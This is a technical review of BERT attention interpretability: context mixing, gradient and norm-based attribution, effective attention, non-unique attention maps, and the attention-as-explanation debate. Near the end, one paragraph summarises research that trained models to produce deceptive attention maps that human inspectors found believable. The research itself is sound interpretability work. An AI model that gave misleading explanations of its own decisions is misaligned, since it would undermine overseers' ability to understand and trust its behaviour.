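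A word can usually be identified from its final embedding, even if it supplies only a tenth of that embedding. For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a hidden embedding back into the input vector at the same position. They then looked for the input vector in the same sentence pair that was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, this was the right vector for 93% of tokens in sentences the map had not seen in training. Guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

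The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a hidden embedding has two numbers, 0.1 from the word itself and 0.9 from its context. The word's share is 10%, but a linear map can multiply the first number by ten, drop the second, and recover the word perfectly. An embedding with 768 numbers has plenty of room to keep the word's small contribution separate from everything else. Pretraining also encourages this separation, because some of the tokens BERT must predict are left unchanged in the input, and nothing marks which ones they are.

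The test is easier than it may sound, because the candidates are only the few dozen tokens in the same input. The input vector also includes the position embedding, so any remaining positional information could help identify the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much, citing another study that found BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

They also tried to recover the tokens one, two and three positions away. This worked much less well, and success fell with distance and depth. The drop with distance also suggests that near context leaves a stronger trace, and this evidence doesn't depend on how one adds up gradients.

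For decoder models, recoverability is almost guaranteed. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the usual components of a transformer are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. With probability 1, random starting weights then fall outside the zero-volume set and stay outside it after any finite number of gradient descent steps. In tests on 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, the researchers found no two with the same vector.

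The last token's vector in such a model therefore determines every word of the prompt, including one a thousand tokens back. But the proof puts no lower limit on how much a word has to change the vector. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart. A distant word can be recoverable while contributing almost nothing, so the theorem doesn't settle whether context is local. It also applies to untrained models. It doesn't cover BERT, which isn't a decoder, and it wouldn't explain the 93%, since a difference between two vectors doesn't mean that a simple linear map can recover the word.

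### What a diagonal head collects

Brunner and colleagues traced the output of whole layers. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same method to the output of each head. They used pretrained BERT-base and 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI. They limited inputs to 64 tokens because in longer inputs, different attention weights can give a head the same output.

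Pascual and colleagues first traced each head's output back only to the hidden embeddings it received. For 90% of heads, these contributions had an average correlation of more than 0.85 with the attention weights, and only two heads fell below 0.7. Within a single layer, the map is a good guide to which positions contribute to a head's output. They take the close match as evidence that the gradient method works.

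Then they traced the same outputs back to the input words. After four layers, the correlation with the attention weights was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation across heads was below 0.25.

The attention weights also shift from earlier to later tokens with depth, but this shift largely disappears when contributions are traced back to the input. The researchers plotted how much weight each head gives to every relative position, corrected for how often that position occurs. In the early layers, heads attend mostly to earlier tokens, and three heads in layer 2 give almost no weight to later ones. Deeper in the model, most heads attend more to later tokens. German and Arabic versions of BERT show the same shift. The traced contributions are much more balanced between earlier and later tokens, especially after layer 4. By then, the hidden embedding to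 the right of a word already contains a good deal of information from the left, so a head that attends to the next position also collects earlier context.

The plots show the direction in which heads attend, and the balanced contributions suggest that by the middle layers BERT uses context on both sides of a word. Pascual and colleagues go further than these data when they suggest that BERT, like people, understands language from left to right.

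They also traced examples of the five patterns that Kovaleva and colleagues described. Only the block pattern remained, and only in the first four layers. The vertical and diagonal patterns faded, and heads with those maps looked much like heterogeneous ones, although tokens near the diagonal still tended to contribute the most. Heads that attended to [SEP] were collecting context from across the input, which earlier layers had stored at that token.

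A head in layer 7 that attends only to the previous position receives the hidden embedding that layer 6 produced there. By Brunner and colleagues' figures, the previous word typically supplies about 14% of that embedding. This is usually more than any other single word supplies, so a map of the words' contributions would still show a faint diagonal, with the rest of the context spread around it. In the first three layers, where Clark and colleagues found five of their nine strongly local heads, the attention map is a better guide to the words themselves.

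### How far to trust the measurements

A gradient is a first-order approximation, so it describes the effect of a tiny change. If an input has already pushed some part of the network to its limit, a small change may do nothing even though removing the input would matter a great deal. Kobayashi and colleagues object that the gradient also ignores the size of the input vector. It measures only how strongly the model would respond to a change of a given size. Modarressi and colleagues used a version that multiplies the gradient by the input. It took about two hours on 256 short film reviews, while all their other methods together took five seconds, which helps explain why gradient studies use small samples.

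Vector lengths ignore direction, so two contributions that cancel each other out still both count. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, add that a few unusually large numbers in BERT's vectors can dominate the length. Their method instead scores each contribution by how close it is to the vector the attention step produces. In tests on BERT and two related models, they deleted the tokens each method ranked highest, and their scores predicted the effect on the model's answer better than gradients did.

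A word can be important even when its measured contribution is small. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested this with sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the missing verb has to agree with "pictures", not with the nearer "Martha". BERT got 96% of such items right, so it must be using the deciding word. But raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying that word, and by Kobayashi and colleagues' full measure, BERT appeared to hardly use it.

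The paper's method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the layer's final output changes. It did pick out the deciding word. One likely reason is that the feed-forward network, which the method includes, amplifies some of the small amounts that attention brings in. The 19% figure therefore measures size, not how much BERT relies on context.

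Researchers have no agreed standard for settling these disputes. Modarressi and colleagues use gradients as the reference, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that gradients are unsuitable for studying one layer at a time.

Newer work on BERT still has this problem. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from an artificial starting input to the real one. This avoids relying on a single tiny change, but they have to choose the starting input. On 1,700 newspaper sentences, they compared the contributions computed for a whole layer with those computed by combining its attention and feed-forward parts. The agreement between the two depended heavily on the starting input for the attention part and hardly at all on the one for the feed-forward part.

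Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the contributions within each layer for one sentence. In the first layer, the contributions came mainly from a token and its neighbours. Around the fifth, "The firm's drop in net" drew more on the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", and in the last three layers the contributions were spread fairly evenly. This fits the growth of distant context that Brunner and colleagues found, but it is a single example, and Suzuki and colleagues say they did not quantify the trend.

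Some of the same issues arise with current language models. *ADAG* (2026) traces the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B to individual units in its feed-forward networks. In later layers, most of the attribution for these units went to the marker at the beginning of the text, so the paper leaves the marker out of its profiles. Such a choice can affect whether context looks local. *BOSCH* (2026) describes a score for how local a head is, based on the share of its attention within a fixed window. This is a reasonable way to find heads that can work with a shorter reach, but it measures distance between positions in one layer, and the content at a nearby position may have come from much further away.

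### Whether training produces the locality

Brunner and colleagues say that the locality must be learned, because nothing in the architecture favours nearby tokens. Neither they nor Pascual and colleagues ran the same measurement on a BERT with random weights, which would test this directly.

For BERT, the claim is very plausible even without that control. Its position embeddings start as random numbers, so nothing initially marks position 8 as closer to position 7 than to position 40. Apart from the segment embeddings, nothing else in the encoder depends on word order. Averaged over many random starts, adjacent tokens should therefore contribute no more than distant ones in the same sentence. An untrained BERT would still help check the measurement, since any fall in contribution with distance would have to come from how the researchers added up the contributions.

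The same reasoning fails for decoders. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) examined small models that have no position embeddings. A score measuring the similarity of neighbouring positions rose from around 50% at the input to more than 80% after the first layer, in both trained and untrained models. A decoder blocks out later tokens, so positions 50 and 51 can draw on almost the same tokens, and an untrained head that spreads its weight evenly will give them nearly the same result. Li (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that untrained language models also strongly favour some next tokens over others. A study that finds local context in a decoder therefore needs an untrained model for comparison.

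D'Ascoli and colleagues tracked the average distance over which heads attend in DeiT, an image model, during 300 passes through the training data. At first, the layers became more local. The lower layers stayed local, while the upper ones later spread out again.

*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) shows that the training method also affects whether attention becomes local. Large image transformers trained only on ImageNet don't develop local attention in their early layers, although a smaller one does to some degree. A modern training recipe produced early local attention on sets of 50,000 to 100,000 images. The paper identifies CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, as the decisive part of that recipe.

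## Can different attention maps produce the same output?

When an input to BERT-base has more than 65 tokens, a head could distribute its attention weights in infinitely many other ways and still produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved this in the paper that also traced BERT's hidden embeddings. A head with a diagonal map might therefore produce an output that attention to distant words could have produced just as well. How far this applies to a given head depends on how sharp its diagonal is and how long the input is.

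### The proof

A head's output matrix turns each value vector of 64 numbers into a vector of 768. These transformed vectors form the rows of a matrix $T$, with one row per token. If $A$ is the head's attention map, the head contributes $AT$ to the layer, so each position receives a weighted sum of the rows of $T$.

Each row of $T$ has 768 numbers, but they are all computed from 64, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. If there are more than 64 tokens, some rows must be linear combinations of others, and attention weight can be moved between tokens without changing the output.

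Let $a$ be one row of the attention map for an input of $L$ tokens, and let $n$ be a change to that row. The output stays the same if

$$(a+n)\,T = aT, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad nT = 0$$

The changes that satisfy this condition form a space, called the left null space of $T$, with at least $L-64$ dimensions. The new row also has to be a possible row of attention weights, which adds two requirements:

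1. The weights must still sum to 1, so the numbers in $n$ must sum to 0. This removes at most one dimension and leaves at least $L-64-1$.
2. No weight can be negative. Since the softmax never returns an exact zero, every weight has some room to fall, and a small enough step in any of the remaining directions keeps all weights positive.

A 128-token input has at least 63 such directions, and a 512-token input has at least 447.

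A smaller head makes this easier to follow. Suppose that the rows of $T$ have only two numbers and that four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Here are three ways for the first token to distribute its attention:

| Weights on the four tokens | Where the weight goes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | The token itself and its neighbour | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | The two tokens furthest away | (0.5, 0.5) |
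| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | All tokens equally | (0.5, 0.5) |

The outputs agree because the third token's vector is the sum of the first two, and the fourth token contributes nothing. Exact zero weights keep the arithmetic simple, but the row (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), which a softmax can produce, gives the same output. With four tokens and two dimensions, the weights can change in only $4-2-1=1$ direction without changing the output. This change takes an equal amount of weight from each of the first two tokens and adds that amount to each of the last two.

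### Why a sharp diagonal is harder to replace

The size of the possible change depends on the smallest weights in the row. In the same example, the row (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) can change only by lowering the first two weights together or the last two together, until one of them reaches zero. The weight on the first token can therefore range only from 0.96 to 0.98, while in the table's even row it can range from 0 to 0.5.

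Brunner and colleagues mention this limit. If a row has all its weight on one token, a change can lower only that weight, because the others are already zero. A different row can then give the same output only if the attended token's vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token may therefore have no very different map that gives the same output.

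Few of BERT's heads are that sharp. Even the nine strongly local heads that Clark and colleagues counted can put a good deal of weight elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues don't measure how far the maps of these heads could change.

The map is still an accurate record of where the head attended. The proof rules out inferring the weights from the output. A head can attend to the previous token even if attending elsewhere would have given the rest of the model the same vector.

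The match also depends on the input. If the fourth token's vector were (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the first row in the table would still give (0.5, 0.5), but the second would give (1, 0.5). Over many inputs, heads that attend differently should therefore produce different outputs on some of them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that adds up its heads' outputs into a single number, where each head has one matrix that combines its queries and keys. Heads with different matrices are linearly independent functions of the input, so no linear combination of them can match another on every input. The model's outputs over all inputs therefore determine its heads, except that heads with the same matrix merge into one and may cancel out.

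### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into two parts to get a map that shows only what reaches the output. One part lies in the left null space and has no effect on the output. The other part, which they call effective attention, is at right angles to the first.

Sun and Marasović spell out the calculation. For each head and input, they apply singular value decomposition to the value matrix $V$. This standard method yields a set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span the left null space. They then subtract whatever part of the row lies along those directions:

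$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (a \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

In the four-token example, the two directions are $(1, 1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{3}$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. For the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the part along the first direction is (1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 0) and the part along the second is zero. Subtracting leaves

$$a^{\perp} = \left(\tfrac16, \tfrac16, \tfrac13, 0\right)$$

The other two rows in the table give the same effective attention because their outputs are the same. The weights sum to 2/3, so effective attention is not a probability distribution. Some of its weights can also be negative.

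In this small case, the subtraction removes all weight from the fourth token, which is reasonable because a token with a zero vector adds nothing. But it also gives the third token the largest weight, even though the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) gave that token none. Effective attention has the smallest sum of squares of all the sets of weights that produce the same output, and spreading weight over several tokens lowers that sum. A bright cell in an effective map therefore doesn't show that the head attended there.

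The same tendency to spread weight makes diagonals fainter. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the previous token and its value vectors span all 64 directions. The diagonal entries of the projection matrix then sum to 64, so for an input of $L$ tokens, the head's effective weight on the previous token averages $64/L$ over the tokens it attends to. The average is 0.5 for 128 tokens and 0.125 for 512. With 128 tokens, the other cells in a typical row are about 0.04 in size, positive or negative, so the diagonal would still stand out clearly. It would look half as strong as in the ordinary map of the same head.

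### Effective maps of BERT

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention on the Wikipedia segments from Clark and colleagues' study. Effective attention was identical to raw attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as inputs grew longer. On average, effective attention lacked two peaks found in raw attention: the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and a sharp peak of attention to punctuation in the last few layers.

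Brunner and colleagues also drew the map of one head in layer 4 for a passage of more than 100 tokens about children from military families. The ordinary weights fell mostly on [CLS], [SEP] and the cells near the diagonal. In the effective map, the weight on [CLS] and [SEP] vanished, and the near-diagonal weight weakened but remained. The largest effective weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to an occurrence of "them" 48 positions away. This "them" refers to the same children as the verb's own object. They warn against extrapolating from one example. The weaker diagonal is also roughly what we would expect at this length from the arithmetic above.

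Sun and Marasović tested these observations on more data. They fine-tuned BERT-base with ordinary attention, switched to effective attention when running the test examples, and sorted both kinds of map with Kovaleva's image classifier. The table shows how the share of maps in each class changed, in percent. It leaves out QNLI because its ordinary-attention figures look like a copying error.

| Task | Diagonal | Vertical + diagonal | Vertical | Block |
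|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.4 → 12.8 | 15.2 → 2.8 | 27.9 → 11.5 | 4.5 → 32.6 |
| MRPC | 10.2 → 17.4 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 31.8 → 13.0 | 3.4 → 25.5 |
| STS-B | 8.2 → 10.3 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 35.5 → 13.6 | 4.0 → 36.0 |
| SST-2 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 17.6 → 14.6 | 38.5 → 33.8 |

The share of purely diagonal maps rises on all four tasks with effective attention, but much of the rise could be relabelling, so it may not show that effective attention brings out local patterns. If a mixed map loses its bright [SEP] column, only the diagonal is left and the classifier labels the map as diagonal. The share of maps with any diagonal, pure or mixed, falls from 22.6% to 15.6% on RTE and from 25.1% to 21.0% on MRPC.

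Sun and Marasović also examined what each head in the last layer attends to when it updates [CLS]. [SEP] was among the two most attended kinds of token under ordinary attention on every task except QNLI. Under effective attention, it dropped out of the top two on every task except SST-2, and weight appeared to shift towards nouns, pronouns and verbs. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed, whether it came from [CLS] itself or from another word. The example from Brunner and colleagues doesn't seem typical in this respect.

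These results are puzzling. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, so nearly all of them should be under the 64-token limit, where effective and ordinary maps should be the same. Yet the diagonal share for SST-2 almost doubled. MRPC inputs average 58 tokens, so many of them shouldn't have changed either.

Padding may explain it. Software often pads short inputs with dummy tokens so that all inputs have the same length. A head gives these tokens almost no weight, but they still have value vectors. In the four-token example, suppose the last two tokens are padding. The two real tokens have independent value vectors, so nothing can be removed from their weights (0.5, 0.5). If the calculation includes the padding, the effective weights become (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 0), which puts half of the total on a dummy token. Sun and Marasović define the length in their condition as the maximum input length,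 which they set to 128, and don't explain how they treated padding. If they included it, the table overstates the effect on short inputs.

The classifier is a second reason for caution, because it was trained on ordinary maps, where all weights lie between 0 and 1, and the paper reports no test of its accuracy on effective maps. The general finding that [SEP] columns fade is therefore better supported than the new percentages, especially since Brunner and colleagues also saw this fading in their averages.

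### The 64-token limit

Many attention maps in the literature come from inputs too short for the proof to apply. At 64 tokens or fewer, the value vectors are usually independent of one another, so only one set of weights can produce a given output. The averaged map in the ConvBERT paper may be one of these short cases, since it comes from an MRPC example. Kobayashi and colleagues found that ordinary and effective attention coincide on short inputs, whereas their own measure, which uses vector lengths, differs from the weights at any input length.

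The limit depends on the length of the value vectors, so a designer can raise it by making them longer. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, built an encoder whose value vectors have 512 numbers and whose heads' outputs are added together. In tests on film reviews, the vectors stayed independent up to about 380 tokens. The researchers had expected to reach 512, and suggest that in long texts some token's vector is likely to be a combination of others. The new design classified 87.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for a standard design with keys of 64 numbers. However, the new design has more parameters, and the standard one did better with shorter keys, so the gain isn't necessarily due to unique attention weights.

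### Could the head have produced the other maps?

Bhardwaj and colleagues also object that the proof treats any row of positive numbers that sums to 1 as a possible row of attention, even though a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Each query and key has 64 numbers, so the score matrix $QK^T$ has a rank of at most 64. They therefore count an alternative map only if a score matrix of rank 64 or less could produce it.

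One can test whether a head could have produced an alternative map by recovering the scores from the map's weights. The softmax turns scores into weights, so taking logarithms turns the weights back into scores, apart from a constant in each row that makes no difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a classifier with a single encoder layer on IMDb film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each, all with the same output as the original. Every score matrix they recovered had full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives with other queries and keys.

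That restriction is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that there are no reachable alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues picked their alternatives at random, and maps with low-rank scores are so rare that a random search would almost certainly miss them. Counting how many numbers are free to vary suggests that many reachable alternatives exist. For 128 tokens, queries and keys of this size allow 12,224 numbers in the map to vary independently. Keeping the output fixed imposes 64 equations for each of the 128 rows, or 8,192 equations. The original map satisfies these equations, so unless they are degenerate at that point, there is a family of reachable alternatives around it with about 4,000 dimensions.

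Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, without the softmax, alternative maps exist within the rank limit, and they still describe ordinary attention weights as prone to non-uniqueness. Their argument leaves fewer alternatives but does not rule them all out. For diagonal heads, the next useful step would be to search for the reachable map that differs most from the original and check how much of the diagonal remains.

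### Keeping the weights a probability distribution

Effective attention is awkward to interpret because its weights don't sum to 1. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a version called efficient attention. They add a column of ones to $T$ before computing the null space. The part subtracted from each row of attention weights must then sum to zero as well as leave the output unchanged, so the remaining weights still sum to 1.

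In the four-token example, only the direction $(-1, -1, 1, 1)/2$ remains. All three rows in the table then become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which produces the right output and sums to 1. So the method gives the same answer for all maps with the same output.

Naim and Asher also claim, incorrectly, that efficient weights can never be negative and would therefore form a probability distribution. With the same four tokens, the row (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) becomes (0.73, −0.23, 0.25, 0.25). The claim holds for two tokens, but their proof fails when it extends the claim to longer inputs one token at a time.

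One could require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, then choose the row that meets those conditions with the smallest sum of squares. Brunner and colleagues considered definitions of this kind but found it unclear how to interpret the result. For the sharp row above, this method gives (0.96, 0, 0.02, 0.02), which is close to the original row, whereas efficient attention cuts the same head's largest weight from 0.97 to 0.73. How strong a diagonal looks in a corrected map therefore depends partly on which correction the researcher chooses.

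Naim and Asher tested their method on recurrent networks and other simple models with an attention layer, not on BERT. Replacing ordinary attention with efficient attention changed the predictions by 0.02 to 0.03 on a root-mean-square measure. An exact projection shouldn't change the predictions, and they attribute the difference to approximation errors.

### Other ways to reach the same result

Different attention maps can also produce the same layer output because a layer adds up the contributions of its heads. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many sets of head outputs have the same sum, so the sum alone isn't enough to work out what each head contributed. In BERT-base, however, the 12 heads together produce 768 numbers and the sum also has 768, so someone who knows the output matrices can usually recover each head's output.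 This is harder to do from what the layers above receive, because the residual connection has already added the layer's input to the sum.

Heads can also divide the same work in different ways, like the two heads in the earlier example that split their attention 70:30 and 30:70 between the same neighbours. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies an artificial task with the same ambiguity. One solution gives each head its own positions, and any number of others spread every head's attention over all of them. Training consistently found the solution with separate positions. If BERT's training has a similar preference, it would naturally produce a clean previous-token head even though the task doesn't require one, but results on a small artificial task can't establish that BERT's training has this preference.

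Evidence from another artificial task suggests the opposite. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know which opening bracket is still unmatched. Earlier researchers had found maps that showed attention to that bracket, as one would expect.

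Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model can solve the task with completely even attention. The first layer can mark each bracket with its type and nesting depth, and the second can give matching brackets opposite vectors, so that every completed pair cancels out of the sum. Only the unmatched opening brackets remain, and the feed-forward network can identify the deepest one. Models the researchers trained with fixed, even attention got more than 99% of predictions right.

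They also trained the same architecture, with one head per layer, from 40 random starting points. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their second-layer maps differed widely. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for two random maps. When they fixed the first layer's output by hand, the difference between models fell to 0.24, so how much the maps vary depends on how much the rest of the model can vary.

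These are different models with different value vectors, so the result doesn't show that one BERT head could swap its diagonal for another pattern. But it does weaken the inference from what a task requires to what a particular head does. Even if a model needs to know which word came before, we can't conclude that one of its heads must have a diagonal map, or that the head with the clearest diagonal supplies this information.

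### Does attention explain a model's predictions?

A better-known dispute is about whether attention weights explain why a model made a particular prediction, which is a different question from what one head does. Changing a map may greatly alter a head's output without changing the prediction, since a film-review classifier, for example, only has to choose between positive and negative. An unchanged prediction is therefore much weaker evidence about a head than the unchanged output in Brunner and colleagues' proof.

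Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then use a single attention layer to combine the words' vectors for the prediction.

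Neither expectation held consistently. On film-review sentences, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.4. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by search, often left the model's output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". A constructed alternative put the weight on "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which is clearly negative.

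The correlation was much higher, at 0.69, in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also found that weights were more helpful when the vectors had not yet taken in context. This fits the evidence on how hidden embeddings mix in context. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a lower one, but in many cases it had little effect, and changing the decision often required removing too many weights for them to serve as an explanation.

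Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately from the rest of the model, and separately for each text. No trained model had produced those alternatives. They add that attention can offer one explanation even if others exist. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) repeats the first objection, noting that a model might never produce the altered weights from any real input. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same kind of objection to Brunner's proof.

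Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On news articles, a model that weighted all words equally scored 0.960 and one that learned its weights scored 0.964, so shuffling the weights can hardly matter there. On medical records for diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match an ordinary model's predictions while making their attention weights as different from its weights as possible. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each text. To test whether the sets of weights were equally informative, they gave each set to a simple model that processes every word without its context. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

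| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights were the most useful on three datasets and tied on the fourth, so they carry information about which words matter. On film reviews, the alternative weights were worse than no guidance. These results undermine the claim that all weights that produce the same prediction are equally good explanations. However, weights can be informative about a text without showing how the model reached its answer.

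Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection about impossible weights by training models to produce misleading attention. The models used the weights shown in the maps, and people who inspected the maps found them believable. A genuine map can therefore give the wrong impression of what a prediction depends on. This is no reason to suspect BERT's diagonals in particular, because BERT's pretraining does not reward misleading attention.

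Most of this evidence comes from classifiers with a single attention layer, not from deep models like BERT. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) raises a similar concern about applying the dispute to models that generate text. In GPT-2, OPT and two Llama models, it moves 16–24% of the attention weight and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a wider move towards intervention, in which researchers use maps to form hypotheses about heads and then test those hypotheses by altering or disabling the heads.

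## What does a head write, beyond where it attends?

A head that gives the previous token a weight of 0.6 adds 0.6 times some vector to the token it is updating. The attention map shows the 0.6 but not the vector. Two heads can therefore have identical maps but add opposite vectors, and a head can add too little to matter even where its map shows a high weight.

### Weight times length

In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues rewrote a head's output so that both factors are visible. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, then

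$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that the head adds to every value. The function $f$ transforms each attended vector before the head weights it and adds it to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

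Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to [SEP] and 0.3 to the previous token, and ignore the remaining 0.1. If $f$ turns [SEP] into a vector of length 1 and the previous token into one of length 4, then [SEP] contributes a vector of length 0.6 and the previous token one of length 1.2. The previous token contributes twice as much, but the map would show a bright [SEP] column and a fainter diagonal, and Clark's count of local heads would leave this head out.

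Lengths in BERT usually vary less than that. Kobayashi and colleagues ran pretrained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences, which averaged 122 tokens. For the average head, the standard deviation of $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ was 22% of its mean. Lengths varied most in a layer 2 head, where they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The same researchers also tested their measure on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they picked the German word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest weighted vector. This supports measuring vector length, although the attention in this test runs between two sentences, unlike BERT's. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses a related measure,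 scoring whole heads by the average length of their output vectors before the output matrix is applied.

### Contributions that cancel

A length has no direction. In the example above, the head's total output depends on how the two vectors point relative to each other. The score that Ferrando and colleagues use already takes this into account. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use a measure that can also be negative. They ask how much of the output $o_i$ each weighted vector supplies along the output's own direction:

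$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

These numbers sum to 1 over all attended positions. A negative value means that the token pulls against the result. Here is the invented head again, with weighted vectors of length 0.6 and 1.2:

| Direction of the two vectors | Length of the output | Share from the previous token | Share from [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.8 | 67% | 33% |
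| At right angles | 1.34 | 80% | 20% |
| Opposite | 0.6 | 200% | −100% |

The weights and lengths are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the head writes only a third as much as in the first, because half of what it takes from the previous token cancels out.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four decoder models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by several measures in turn, zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Their measure identified the important tokens best in every model, and raw attention weights did worst. Adding direction brought the largest improvement.

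In Llama-3.1-8B, they also checked how well simpler quantities predict a token's contribution to the combined output of all heads in a layer. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation, weight times length explained 58%, and weight times direction explained 83%, so direction mattered more than length for these tokens. A head's vector can also score low here because other heads outweigh or oppose it, so the 45% doesn't measure how well a map describes its own head's output.

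### Does attention to [SEP] mean "do nothing"?

The [SEP] columns are the best-studied case of high attention weight with little effect. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. They also found that heads updating [SEP] gave more than 90% of their weight to that token and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the explanation they first considered, that [SEP] stores information about the whole segment, because it would then need to attend broadly to collect that information.

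"What Does BERT Look At?" proposes that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, in head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The softmax forces the head to put its weight somewhere, and [SEP] is present in every input.

Clark and colleagues computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error in predicting masked words. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention would affect the error very little.

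Kobayashi and colleagues then supplied a mechanism. They compared each attention weight with the length of the vector that it multiplies, using rank correlations over all heads and inputs:

| Attended token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Where heads attend strongly to [SEP], $f$ usually makes the [SEP] vector short. The short vector largely cancels the large attention weight, so [SEP] contributes little.

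These results agree, but they aren't independent. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output at position $i$. The response to a change in one weight is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

A short $f(x_j)$ makes the gradient small almost automatically, so the small gradients Clark found could be largely due to the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured a year later.

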